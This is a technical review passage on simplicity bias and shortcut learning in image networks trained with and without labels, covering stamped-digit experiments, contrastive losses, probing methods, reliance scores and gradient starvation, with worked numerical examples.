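# Simplicity bias and shortcut learning in supervised and unsupervised representation learning

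## Easy features, shortcuts and the two kinds of training

Neural networks tend to learn the features that are easiest to extract from their input and to neglect harder features that would fit the training data as well or better. This tendency, called simplicity bias, appears in networks trained with or without labels. It matters when people reuse a trained network, because the new task may depend on a feature the network neglected.

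For *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) took photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and copied a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection onto nine fixed places in each one. A network can tell a photograph of a dog stamped with 7s from other pictures by the dog or by the 7s. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on the object labels, its accuracy on objects hardly changed with the number of different digits in the dataset. When they trained without labels, that number had a large effect. Using more different digits made the network represent digits better and objects worse.

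### Features and what makes one easy

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a vector of numbers, called the input's representation. A ResNet-50, for example, produces 2,048 numbers for each picture. A feature is a property of the input, such as its colour, a digit stamped on it or the class of the object it shows. The representation may or may not encode a given feature.

This definition is loose. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the field has no general and rigorous definition, and that this is why so many studies use semi-synthetic images. Experimenters put the features into these images themselves, so they know exactly what the network could have learned. The stamped photograph is one example. Such images give experimenters more control but are less realistic, as Chen, Luo and Li concede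 about their own datasets.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the training label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input, regardless of predictivity. They propose that a feature is more available when it is amplified, for example by covering more pixels or varying over a larger range, and when recovering it takes less nonlinear computation. An easy feature is highly available to a given network, while a hard one takes that network more computation or training. The stamped digit is plausibly easy in both respects, since it consists of a few strokes repeated nine times, while dogs vary in breed, pose and lighting.

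The designer of a dog detector wants the network to recognize dogs by the animal itself, so the animal is the core feature. If every dog photograph in the training set is stamped with a 3, but the detector will later run on unstamped photographs, the digit is a shortcut feature, because it works on the training data and fails in the intended use. For someone who wants to sort pictures by their digits, the digit is the core feature. Many papers use "spurious feature" to mean roughly the same thing as "shortcut feature". Hermann and colleagues observe that "spurious" more often refers to an accident in a badly built dataset, and "shortcut" to a feature that models easily come to rely on.

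### Training on labels

A classifier puts a final layer on top of the encoder, which gives each class $c$ a score $s_c$. The usual training loss is cross-entropy. For an example whose correct label is $y$,

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_c e^{s_c}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If there are only two classes and a photograph of a dog scores 2 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", the probability of "dog" is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the difference between the scores grows from 2 to 5, the probability rises to 0.993 and the loss falls to 0.007.

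The gradient on the correct score has a size of one minus this probability, so it drops from 0.12 to 0.007. It depends only on the scores, so if reading the digit has already produced a lead of 5, very little gradient is left for learning what a dog looks like.

This also suggests why the stamped digits did so little harm in Chen, Luo and Li's labelled training. The digits were not systematically related to the object classes, so reading them did not lower the loss. In the invented training set where every dog carries a 3, reading the digits would be enough to identify the dogs.

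### Training by contrast

Training without labels needs some other task, and contrastive learning creates one from the images themselves. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a widely used version of this method.

1. Take a batch of $N$ pictures and make two views of each. A view is a randomly altered copy, which SimCLR produces by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring.
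2. Pass all $2N$ views through the encoder, and then through a small extra network, the projection head, which maps each representation to a shorter vector.
3. Pick one view as the anchor. The other view of the same picture is its positive, and the remaining $2(N-1)$ views are its negatives. A batch of 4,096 pictures gives each anchor 8,190 negatives.
4. Adjust the weights so that the anchor's vector becomes more similar to the positive's and less similar to the negatives'. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.
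5. After training, throw the projection head away and keep the encoder.

The loss in step 4 goes by the name InfoNCE, which comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It is again a cross-entropy, with the candidate views in the place of the classes, and the correct answer is the positive. If $s^+$ is the anchor's similarity to its positive and $s_1^-, \dots, s_m^-$ are its similarities to $m$ negatives, then

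$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{s_i^-/\tau}}.$$

The temperature is $\tau$. Suppose the anchor is a view of the dog with the 7 and there are two negatives. The similarities below are invented. Each candidate's share is its fraction of the denominator, and the positive's share is the probability of picking correctly.

| Candidate | Similarity to anchor | Share at τ = 0.5 | Share at τ = 0.1 |
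|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: the other view of the same picture | 0.9 | 0.606 | 0.982 |
| Negative: another dog, stamped with a 1 | 0.5 | 0.272 | 0.018 |
| Negative: a truck, stamped with an 8 | 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.0003 |
| Loss | | 0.50 | 0.018 |

Training pushes each negative away from the anchor in proportion to its share. At a temperature of 0.5, it pushes the other dog about twice as hard as the truck, and at 0.1, 55 times as hard. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives that the network separates least well from the anchor.

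As with labels, the formula uses only the similarities. The two views of the stamped photograph share both the dog and the 7, so an encoder can identify the positive by either one. The more distinct handwritten digits the dataset contains, the better the digit alone identifies the picture.

Colour can provide a shortcut in ordinary photographs too. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that crops from one photograph usually have similar colour distributions, and that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell photographs apart. They conjectured that networks use this shortcut when cropping is the only alteration, and they added colour distortion to prevent it.

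Success at the contrastive task is therefore a poor measure of representation quality. In the same paper, lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the share of correctly identified positives from 87.8% to 90.5%, but reduced linear probe accuracy on ImageNet from 64.4% to 59.7%. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the frozen representation, here to recognise ImageNet's object classes.

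*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) introduces a third loss, the supervised contrastive loss, which combines the two kinds of training. It treats every example in the batch with the anchor's label as a positive and every example with a different label as a negative. The loss scores each positive against all the other views in the batch and averages the results. Two dogs with different digits now form a positive pair, so positives no longer reliably share a digit. But a terrier and a greyhound also form a positive pair, so the loss pulls their representations together. If the subclasses within a label become indistinguishable in the representation, this is called class collapse.

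### Simplicity bias, shortcuts and feature suppression

Simplicity bias is a tendency of the learner, while a shortcut is a fact about the training data and the intended use. Feature suppression is an outcome in the representation, which lacks one feature because another already solves the training task. Papers often use the three terms interchangeably.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped a scattered set of failures under the name "shortcut learning". One network recognised cows on grass but not on beaches. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by spotting a metal token that identified the hospital. The idea was much older. Machine learning researchers already spoke of "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", and comparative psychologists spoke of "unintended cue learning", as when rats that seemed to tell colours apart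 in a maze were smelling the paint.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In the paper's toy example, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of an image and moons in the other two corners. A small fully connected network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. Position and shape predicted the label equally well in the training images, so the network could not have learned from them that shape was the intended rule. A test set with the same arrangement would not have revealed the problem.

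Earlier work had used simplicity bias to explain why neural networks generalise well, but had left "simple" vague. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied the drawbacks of this bias. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. For example, telling white swans from bears by colour takes a nearly straight boundary and fails only on polar bears, while using shape almost never fails but takes a complicated boundary. In their artificial datasets, networks could ignore every feature except the simplest.

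Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) formally define feature suppression in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* An encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its representations is the same whatever value the feature takes. It distinguishes the feature if different values lead to representations that never overlap. On the stamped photographs, an encoder suppresses the object if dogs and trucks are spread over the representation space in the same way. Most real encoders fall between these two extremes. Robinson and colleagues also proved that an encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss while suppressing a feature.

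The three can occur separately. The stars-and-moons data contained a position shortcut, but a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have taken it. An encoder can suppress colour without harm if no later task needs colour. And a classifier can take a shortcut by basing its decisions on the digit while the underlying representation still encodes the dog, the core feature. A new final layer may be enough to repair that classifier, but it cannot help if the encoder retains no information about the dog.

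### When the same tendency helps

The case for simplicity bias rests on how many functions can fit the same training set. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on functions that turn seven binary inputs into one binary output. The networks learned from 64 of the 128 possible inputs and had to predict the outputs for the rest. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit the 64 training cases perfectly, and one picked at random does no better than chance on the others. Ordinary networks did far better when the target function was simple. The researchers then weakened the networks' bias toward simple functions by starting training from more widely spread random weights, which made performance on the simple targets significantly worse. On very complex targets, both versions did poorly.

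So the bias helped where the target was simple. Whether it explains good generalisation more broadly is debatable. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that the classical theorems concern the class of functions a learner can choose from. If that class is limited enough, training error is a good guide to error on new data. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function with good generalisation. How simple a function is also depends on the language used to describe it. Finding a simple rule therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will generalise well.

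Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put the benefit and the harm into one formula. They model an ideal learner that chooses the rule $p$ with the lowest total cost

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of bits per label that the rule wastes through imperfect prediction. A hard rule replaces an easy one when

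$$N > \frac{L_{\text{hard}} - L_{\text{easy}}}{D_{\text{easy}} - D_{\text{hard}}}.$$

Suppose the rule "a 3 means dog" takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label because some dogs carry the wrong digit, while a rule that recognises dogs takes 61,000 bits and wastes none. The ideal learner switches from the digit to the dog at 200,000 photographs, when the 0.3 bits saved on each label add up to the 60,000 extra bits needed to describe the longer rule. If every dog carries the right digit, the longer rule saves nothing and the learner never switches, however much data it gets. This fits the observation of Geirhos and colleagues that larger datasets rarely get rid of shortcuts.

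More data can also do harm. A third rule might predict the training labels even better by memorising watermarks specific to each source of images, but fail on images from a new source. This rule is too long to be favoured when the dataset is small, so simplicity bias keeps the learner using the core feature. In experiments on coloured, watermarked digits, Marty and colleagues found that real networks moved between features in the order the formula predicts.

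### Where a practitioner can intervene

According to Geirhos and colleagues, the training data, optimiser, architecture and loss together determine which solutions a network learns easily.

Changing the data can remove a shortcut or make it less predictive, for instance by stamping digits at random. In contrastive training, the choice of views and pairs can do the same, because it determines which features positives share and which features distinguish them from negatives. If a view crops out or scrambles the digit, the model has to use the dog to find the positive.

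The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the weights. The standard one, stochastic gradient descent, favours simple functions. Large learning rates favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small ones make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise individual examples.

A network's architecture changes which features are available to it. Convolution, for example, changes the availability of information about position. These effects are often hard to foresee because most of the assumptions built into a network are implicit.

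The loss function determines how much pressure a network is under to learn other features once an easy one has solved the task. Under cross-entropy, that pressure fades quickly. Geirhos and colleagues cite a modified version of cross-entropy that forces a network to use all the available information.

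## Measuring which features a network has learned

Because a shortcut can raise ordinary test accuracy too, researchers test for each feature separately. For the stamped photographs, the procedure has four steps.

1. Name the features the network could have learned. Here they include the object, the digit and the colours of the photograph.
2. Build or find images in which these features vary independently, so that a 3 is as common on trucks as on dogs.
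3. Freeze the encoder and train a linear probe on the representation for each feature.
4. Give the whole network images in which the features conflict, such as a dog with the digit that went with trucks during training, and record which feature the answers follow.

Step 3 tests whether the representation contains a feature and step 4 tests whether the network uses it, and the results can differ. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard one, which depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The hard feature agreed with the label in 90% of the examples, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. Probes could read the easy feature fairly accurately even when it was useless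 for predicting the label, but they could read the hard feature reliably only when the network used it. In networks like these, an unused easy feature is probably still in the representation, while an unused hard one may never have been there.

### Datasets with known features

Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature is an artificial dataset of 100,000 images, with 100 for each combination of ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures. Experimenters can draw training sets from it that vary how strongly two features are correlated. For example, the share of triangles that are red can be set anywhere from 10%, where there is no correlation, to 100%. Chen and colleagues built DigitOnImageNet, the set of stamped photographs, along with MultiDigits and RandBit.

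| Dataset | Competing features | What the experimenter controls | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature | Shape, colour and texture of one object | How often two features coincide | The objects are far simpler than those in photographs |
| DigitOnImageNet | A photographed object and a digit stamped on it nine times | The number of different digits | Nobody knows how much information the digits carry |
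| MultiDigits | Two digits on one canvas, one 20 pixels wide and the other 20 to 80 | The size of the second digit | It tests size but not different kinds of feature |
| RandBit | An ordinary image and a random number in extra channels beside red, green and blue | The exact number of bits in the random number | Real images have no such channels |
| Dominoes | A digit and a photograph, one above the other | Which digits go with which objects | The features never overlap, as they often do in real scenes |
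| Waterbirds | A bird and the land or water behind it | How often the bird matches its background | Backgrounds differ in many ways at once |

RandBit is the most artificial of these and allows the most exact measurement. The augmentations do not change the extra channels, so two views of a picture always share the whole random number. RandBit therefore tests how a contrastive loss handles a perfectly reliable easy feature, but it reveals little about vision.

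The Waterbirds dataset, which combines birds from one photo collection with scenes from another, is closer to ordinary use. The usual metric is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird type (waterbird or landbird) and background (water or land). Average accuracy can hide failures on waterbirds over land if the test set contains few of them. But a low worst-group accuracy doesn't show what property of the background the network uses, which could be its colour, texture or large area.

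### Checking what a probe has found

Probes can read many features even from untrained networks. Hermann and Lampinen found that a linear probe could identify colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. In another test, each picture showed a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. Probes on the untrained network identified the large and the small letters with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

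High probe accuracy does not prove that a network learned a feature during training. Running the same probe on the same architecture with random weights provides a baseline. If the trained network scores higher, training has strengthened the feature, and if it scores lower, training has suppressed it. Each feature needs its own baseline because accuracy on an untrained network varies between features. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on MultiDigits, probes on an untrained ResNet-18 identified 16.5% of digits 20 pixels wide and 29.0% of digits 80 pixels wide.

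The images used for probing also affect the result. If every dog in the probe's training set appears with a 3, a probe for dogs can succeed by detecting the digit. Hermann and Lampinen trained their probes on images with uncorrelated features for this reason, and Chen and colleagues placed only one digit on the canvas when they probed MultiDigits.

Testing on core-only images applies the same idea to the whole classifier. For the dog detector, these are photographs without digits. If the two classes are equally common and accuracy falls from 95% on stamped photographs to 50% (chance) on unstamped ones, the detector has probably relied on the digit. Some of the fall could also occur because unstamped photographs look unfamiliar to the detector. Stamping the test photographs with random digits avoids this problem.

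If the detector fails on core-only images, its encoder may still represent the dog. To check, one can freeze the encoder, train a new final layer on images in which the digit no longer predicts the object, and test again on core-only images. If accuracy recovers, the encoder had already learned to represent the dog.

This check works only if the new training images break the link between the features. Hermann and colleagues trained a new final layer on a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, using bird photographs in which the background helped predict the type of bird. The resulting classifier still relied on the background when it was clear and informative.

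A linear probe can also miss a feature that the representation encodes nonlinearly. Hermann and Lampinen therefore repeated their test on the binary lists with nonlinear probes, which recovered the suppressed hard feature only slightly better. Yet linear probes could decode individual input values with about 80% accuracy, even from the half of the list that did not help to predict the label. So the networks had kept much of the information needed to compute the hard feature but had not combined it. A powerful enough probe could learn to combine that information itself, so its success would be weak evidence that the network had computed the feature.

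### Varying predictivity and availability

To find out why a network prefers one feature, an experimenter has to change how easy the feature is to extract without changing how well it predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues generate artificial data for this purpose. Each example has a label $y$ of $-1$ or $+1$, a shortcut value $z_s$ and a core value $z_c$. Both values follow bell curves with a variance of 1, centred on $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$. The predictivity of feature $i$ is the probability that its sign matches the label:

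$$\rho_i = \Pr\left(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\right).$$

Moving the centres further from zero raises it. With $\mu_i = 1.28$, for example, the predictivity is 0.9.

The network never sees these values directly. It receives a vector of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions. The amplification $\alpha_i$ sets how strongly a feature shows up in the input. The second control is nesting. Before adding the two terms together, the experimenter can pass one of them through a random network with $\eta_i$ layers. The feature is still in the input, but recovering it requires undoing all those layers. Both controls change availability and leave predictivity as it was.

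When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on a less predictive feature, such as a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the core feature. They also relied more on a lightly nested feature than on a deeply nested one with the same amplification. Depth and nonlinear units increase the effect.

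Hermann and colleagues found the same thing with images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and a ResNet-18 favoured the circle when it was four times as large, even if it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, they kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and made the background more predictive. Accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted fell much more than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey raised accuracy on those images. Changing the background's availability in these ways gives better evidence than the accuracy gap alone, because it tests the proposed cause directly.

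### Scoring reliance on a shortcut

The simplest way to measure how much a network uses a feature is to shuffle that feature. Marty and colleagues randomly shuffle a feature's values among the test images and record how far accuracy falls. They also build test sets in which only one feature still predicts the label. For the stamped photographs, we can shuffle the digits while leaving the objects in place, and then do the reverse.

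Hermann and colleagues' reliance score compares the two features directly. It uses $n$ test examples, called probes, that cover all combinations of the feature values evenly:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right).$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's output for probe $i$. The first sum measures how closely the outputs follow the shortcut feature, and the second measures how closely they follow the core feature.

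Some reliance on a shortcut can be statistically justified, because the shortcut may carry extra information about the training labels. The shortcut bias is therefore the network's reliance minus that of the best possible classifier:

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

Hermann and colleagues say the reliance score ranges from $-1$ to $+1$, but do not specify how to code the answers. If the answers were coded as $-1$ and $+1$, like the labels, a network that followed only the shortcut would score 2. Coding them as 0 and 1 keeps the score within the range.

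Suppose there are 100 probes, 25 of each kind below, and we score the answer "dog" as 1 and "truck" as 0. Some dogs are half hidden and some digits are badly written, so even the best classifier sometimes relies on the digit. All the numbers are invented.

| | Answers of "dog" by the network | Answers of "dog" by the best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dog with a 3 | 25 | 25 |
| Dog with an 8 | 5 | 15 |
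| Truck with a 3 | 20 | 10 |
| Truck with an 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum for the digit | 45 − 5 = 40 | 35 − 15 = 20 |
| Sum for the object | 30 − 20 = 10 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Reliance | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The shortcut bias is 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8. Hermann and colleagues give the bias the same range as the reliance score, but the difference between two such scores could reach 2 if the network used only the digit and the best classifier used only the object.

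On real photographs nobody knows the best possible classifier. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, propose a score that does without one. It uses pairs of examples that share one feature and differ in the other. For each type of pair, they calculate how often the network gives both examples the same answer, minus how often the true labels are the same:

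$$S = \Pr(\text{same answer}) - \Pr(\text{same label}).$$

A network that classifies by the digit alone gives different answers for two dogs with different digits, although their labels match, so $S = 0 - 1 = -1$. It gives the same answer for a dog and a truck with the same digit, although their labels differ, so $S = 1 - 0 = 1$. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two scores, which is 1 for this network and 0 for one that always classifies by the object.

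This version assumes that the core feature determines the label perfectly, so it does not account for cases where using a shortcut is justified. Li and colleagues also prove that, under their definition, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has at least one shortcut feature. A low score for the digit does not rule out another shortcut that nobody named in step 1.

### Why similarity measures can mislead

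Instead of testing for each feature separately, some researchers examine the overall structure of a representation or compare it with another network's. Easy features can dominate the result. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) trained networks to report two features of a list of binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new examples.

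The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the representation each feature explains. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the representation $\phi(x)$ from the feature's value $f(x)$, and calculated

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W f(x) - \phi(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x)\rVert^2},$$

where $W$ contains the regression weights and $\phi(x)$ has its average subtracted. In the example that Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) give in *Representation biases*, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the two directions with the most variance, a common way to inspect a representation, displayed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature.

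The hard feature's small share was still important. Shifting the representation along the direction that encoded it flipped the network's answers about that feature and left its answers about the easy one unchanged. Flipping answers about the hard feature took a much smaller shift than flipping answers about the easy one.

Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since training on the hard feature first narrowed it. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways that produce different representations, which spreads its variance over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted all the patterns of its inputs, the gap disappeared. A feature present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. The bias can also reverse, as in ResNets trained to predict colour, texture and shape, where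 shape explained the most variance although the networks learned it most slowly.

Comparing networks can also be a misleading test of which features they have learned. Representational similarity analysis takes a fixed set of inputs, measures how far apart each pair lies in each network's representation, and correlates the two sets of distances. Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020 that networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled networks trained on the easy one alone, so high similarity to a trusted encoder is weak evidence that a new one has kept the hard features. Low similarity doesn't prove that it has lost them, because two networks trained to recognise texture had a similarity of only 0.41 on Trifeature, compared with 0.62 for two untrained networks.

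### Measuring simplicity itself

The tests so far require someone to name the features. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 instead try to measure how simple a trained network's function is as a whole. A common starting point is to blend one image gradually into another and add up the changes in the network's output along the way, which should be small if the function is simple.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) point out in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* that this sum can be large for a simple function if its outputs are large. On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, the straight line $10x$ changes by a total of 10 and the wave $\sin(2\pi x)$ by only 4, so the line would count as more complex.

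An alternative method splits images into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies), and blends only one frequency band at a time. It then divides the network's sensitivity to low frequencies by its sensitivity to high frequencies. A higher ratio indicates a stronger simplicity bias.

One test of the measure used CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, with adjustments meant to make the models' functions simpler. In a version based on ResNet-50, the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42 as the adjustment was strengthened, while the older measure stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. With the larger ResNet-101, the ratio also rose overall, with one dip. The test depends on the adjustments actually making the functions simpler. The measure also equates simplicity with coarse patterns, so it would wrongly count a shortcut made of fine detail, such as a watermark, as complex.

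Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, also blend pairs of examples, but fit a polynomial to the output along each path. They write it as a sum of standard polynomials of degree $k$ with coefficients $c_k$, and define the effective degree and its normalised version as

$$\mathrm{ED} = \sum_k |c_k|\,k, \qquad \mathrm{ED}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_k |c_k|\,k}{\sum_k |c_k|}.$$

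The line $10x$ has an effective degree of 5 and the wave about 3.1, so the raw version still wrongly ranks the line above the wave. The normalised values are 0.5 for the line and about 2.3 for the wave, which is the sensible order.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with 27 combinations of settings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. Effective degree correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test accuracy than did the size of the weights or the sharpness of the loss (how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly). For each comparison they reported whichever version of a measure correlated best, so a user who has to choose a version in advance may see weaker results. A network can also have a small gap while relying on a shortcut.

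It is also unclear whether a simpler function is better. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and Jiang let networks learn their own activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside each unit. On image tasks, the results were nearly identical to those from standard activation functions. On tabular data and in some cases of shortcut learning, activation functions that favoured more complex solutions worked better. They conclude that researchers still need ways to describe a network's biases beyond "complexity".

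Marty and colleagues measure simplicity for one feature at a time, which makes their method more useful for predicting shortcuts. They shuffle every other feature in the training data, so that the network can learn only the one of interest. Then they train networks on larger and larger subsets and test each on the next block of examples. The description length of the rule is the total loss on these new examples in excess of what the final network would have incurred:

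$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[-\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i)\right].$$

Here $p_i$ is the network trained on the examples before example $i$, and $p_N$ is the final network. Suppose the loss is 1 bit per new example for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 200, 0.2 bits for the next 400 and 0.1 bits from then on. The total excess over the final loss is 90 + 80 + 40 = 210 bits. A feature that the network learns from fewer examples has a shorter description.

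These lengths are used as the values of $L(p)$ in the formula for when a hard rule replaces an easy one. Across variations of the coloured, watermarked digits, the dataset sizes at which the formula predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which trained networks switched. However, the networks switched gradually, using both features for a while, whereas the formula predicts a sudden jump. The method also requires data in which each feature can be shuffled separately, which is easy for these digits but much harder for ordinary photographs.

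## What supervised training learns and what it drops

Once an easy feature has made a network confident, cross-entropy leaves little gradient for learning anything else. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formalised this effect in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) and argued that it is a leading reason classifiers learn some predictive features and neglect others.

### How an easy feature starves a hard one

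Consider a linear classifier that labels photographs as dogs ($y = +1$) or trucks ($y = -1$). Its output is $f(x) = w_e x_e + w_h x_h$, where $x_e$ is an easy feature (the digit) and $x_h$ a hard one (the object). The margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive when the answer is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. The cross-entropy loss on one example and its gradient are

$$L = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}\, y x_j.$$

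The fraction $1/(1+e^m)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label. It multiplies every gradient, so call it the gradient factor.

Suppose both features predict the label perfectly, but the digit has strength 4 and the object strength 1, so that $x_e = 4y$ and $x_h = y$. Every training step then changes the two weights in the ratio 4 to 1. If they start at zero, they stay proportional to $(4, 1)$. Writing them as $4c$ and $c$ gives a margin of

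$$m = 4 \cdot 4c + 1 \cdot c = 17c.$$

The digit supplies 16/17 of the margin, or 94%, because its input value and its weight are each 4 times larger.

| Margin | Gradient factor | Weight on the digit | Weight on the object | Training time (margin 5 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.35 | 0.59 | 145 |

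The times assume very small training steps. Without the digit, the weight on the object would reach 2.07 in the time it takes to reach 0.29 here, so the digit cuts the weight to about a seventh.

If we swap the digits at test time, so that dogs carry the digit that trucks had and vice versa, the margin becomes $-16c + c = -15c$. This is always negative, so the classifier gets every example wrong. If training stopped when the margin was 5, the classifier is about 99% confident in each wrong answer. If we remove the digits instead, the margin is $c$ and every answer is right, though with only 57% confidence. The classifier learned something about the object, but the digit outweighs it. Longer training doesn't help, because both weights keep growing in the same ratio.

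That fixed ratio would appear under any loss that depends only on the margin, since the two features coincide in every example. Real training sets also contain examples without the shortcut. The gradient for the object sums over all examples, each weighted by its gradient factor, so the photographs that the network already fits using the digit contribute almost nothing. The network has to learn about the object from the few photographs where the digit is missing or wrong.

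Pezeshki and colleagues' formal version covers very wide networks, whose outputs are nearly linear in the weights, trained with a penalty on large weights. It describes each feature $j$ by its strength $s_j$ and by the trained network's response to it, $z_j^*$. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{\mathrm{d} z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making feature 1 stronger weakens the response to feature 2. They prove that this holds for two slightly coupled features when the first is the stronger one. The linear example behaves in the same way. At a fixed margin, the object supplies half of it if the digit also has strength 1, but only 1/17 if the digit has strength 4. The theorem treats features as perpendicular directions, however, so it would count two features that always coincide as one.

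In one test, a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two classes of points that formed interlocking crescents in a plane. It learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

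Gradient starvation may also explain failures on photographs. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond from dark hair on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. The network reached 94.6% accuracy on average, but only 40.4% on the group it classified least accurately.

They also trained a network to tell low digits from high ones, with colour as a shortcut. It scored 23.7% when the colours were mostly reversed, while a network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. This is weaker evidence for starvation, because even a statistically optimal classifier would have relied on colour. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images, but shape matched it in only 75%, because the researchers had corrupted a quarter of the labels.

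Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can be useful. If the dominant feature also works on new data, leaving the weaker ones unlearned protects the network from overfitting. They propose spectral decoupling, a penalty on large outputs, for cases where the weaker features matter.

### Why a perfect core feature can still lose

If a few photographs of dogs carry the wrong digit, they keep a large gradient factor until the network finds some way to classify them. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the network can do this by memorising noise instead of learning what a dog looks like.

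In their experiment, each input was a list of 300 numbers. One number, the core feature, always equalled the label, which was +1 or −1. Another, the shortcut, was +10 or −10, and its sign matched the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The other 298 were random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of about 10<sup>−9</sup>, but its test accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes through the data. A classifier that used only the core feature would have been 100% accurate on both sets.

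The explanation lies in which of the many perfect classifiers gradient descent finds. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy converges to the direction of the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1:

$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

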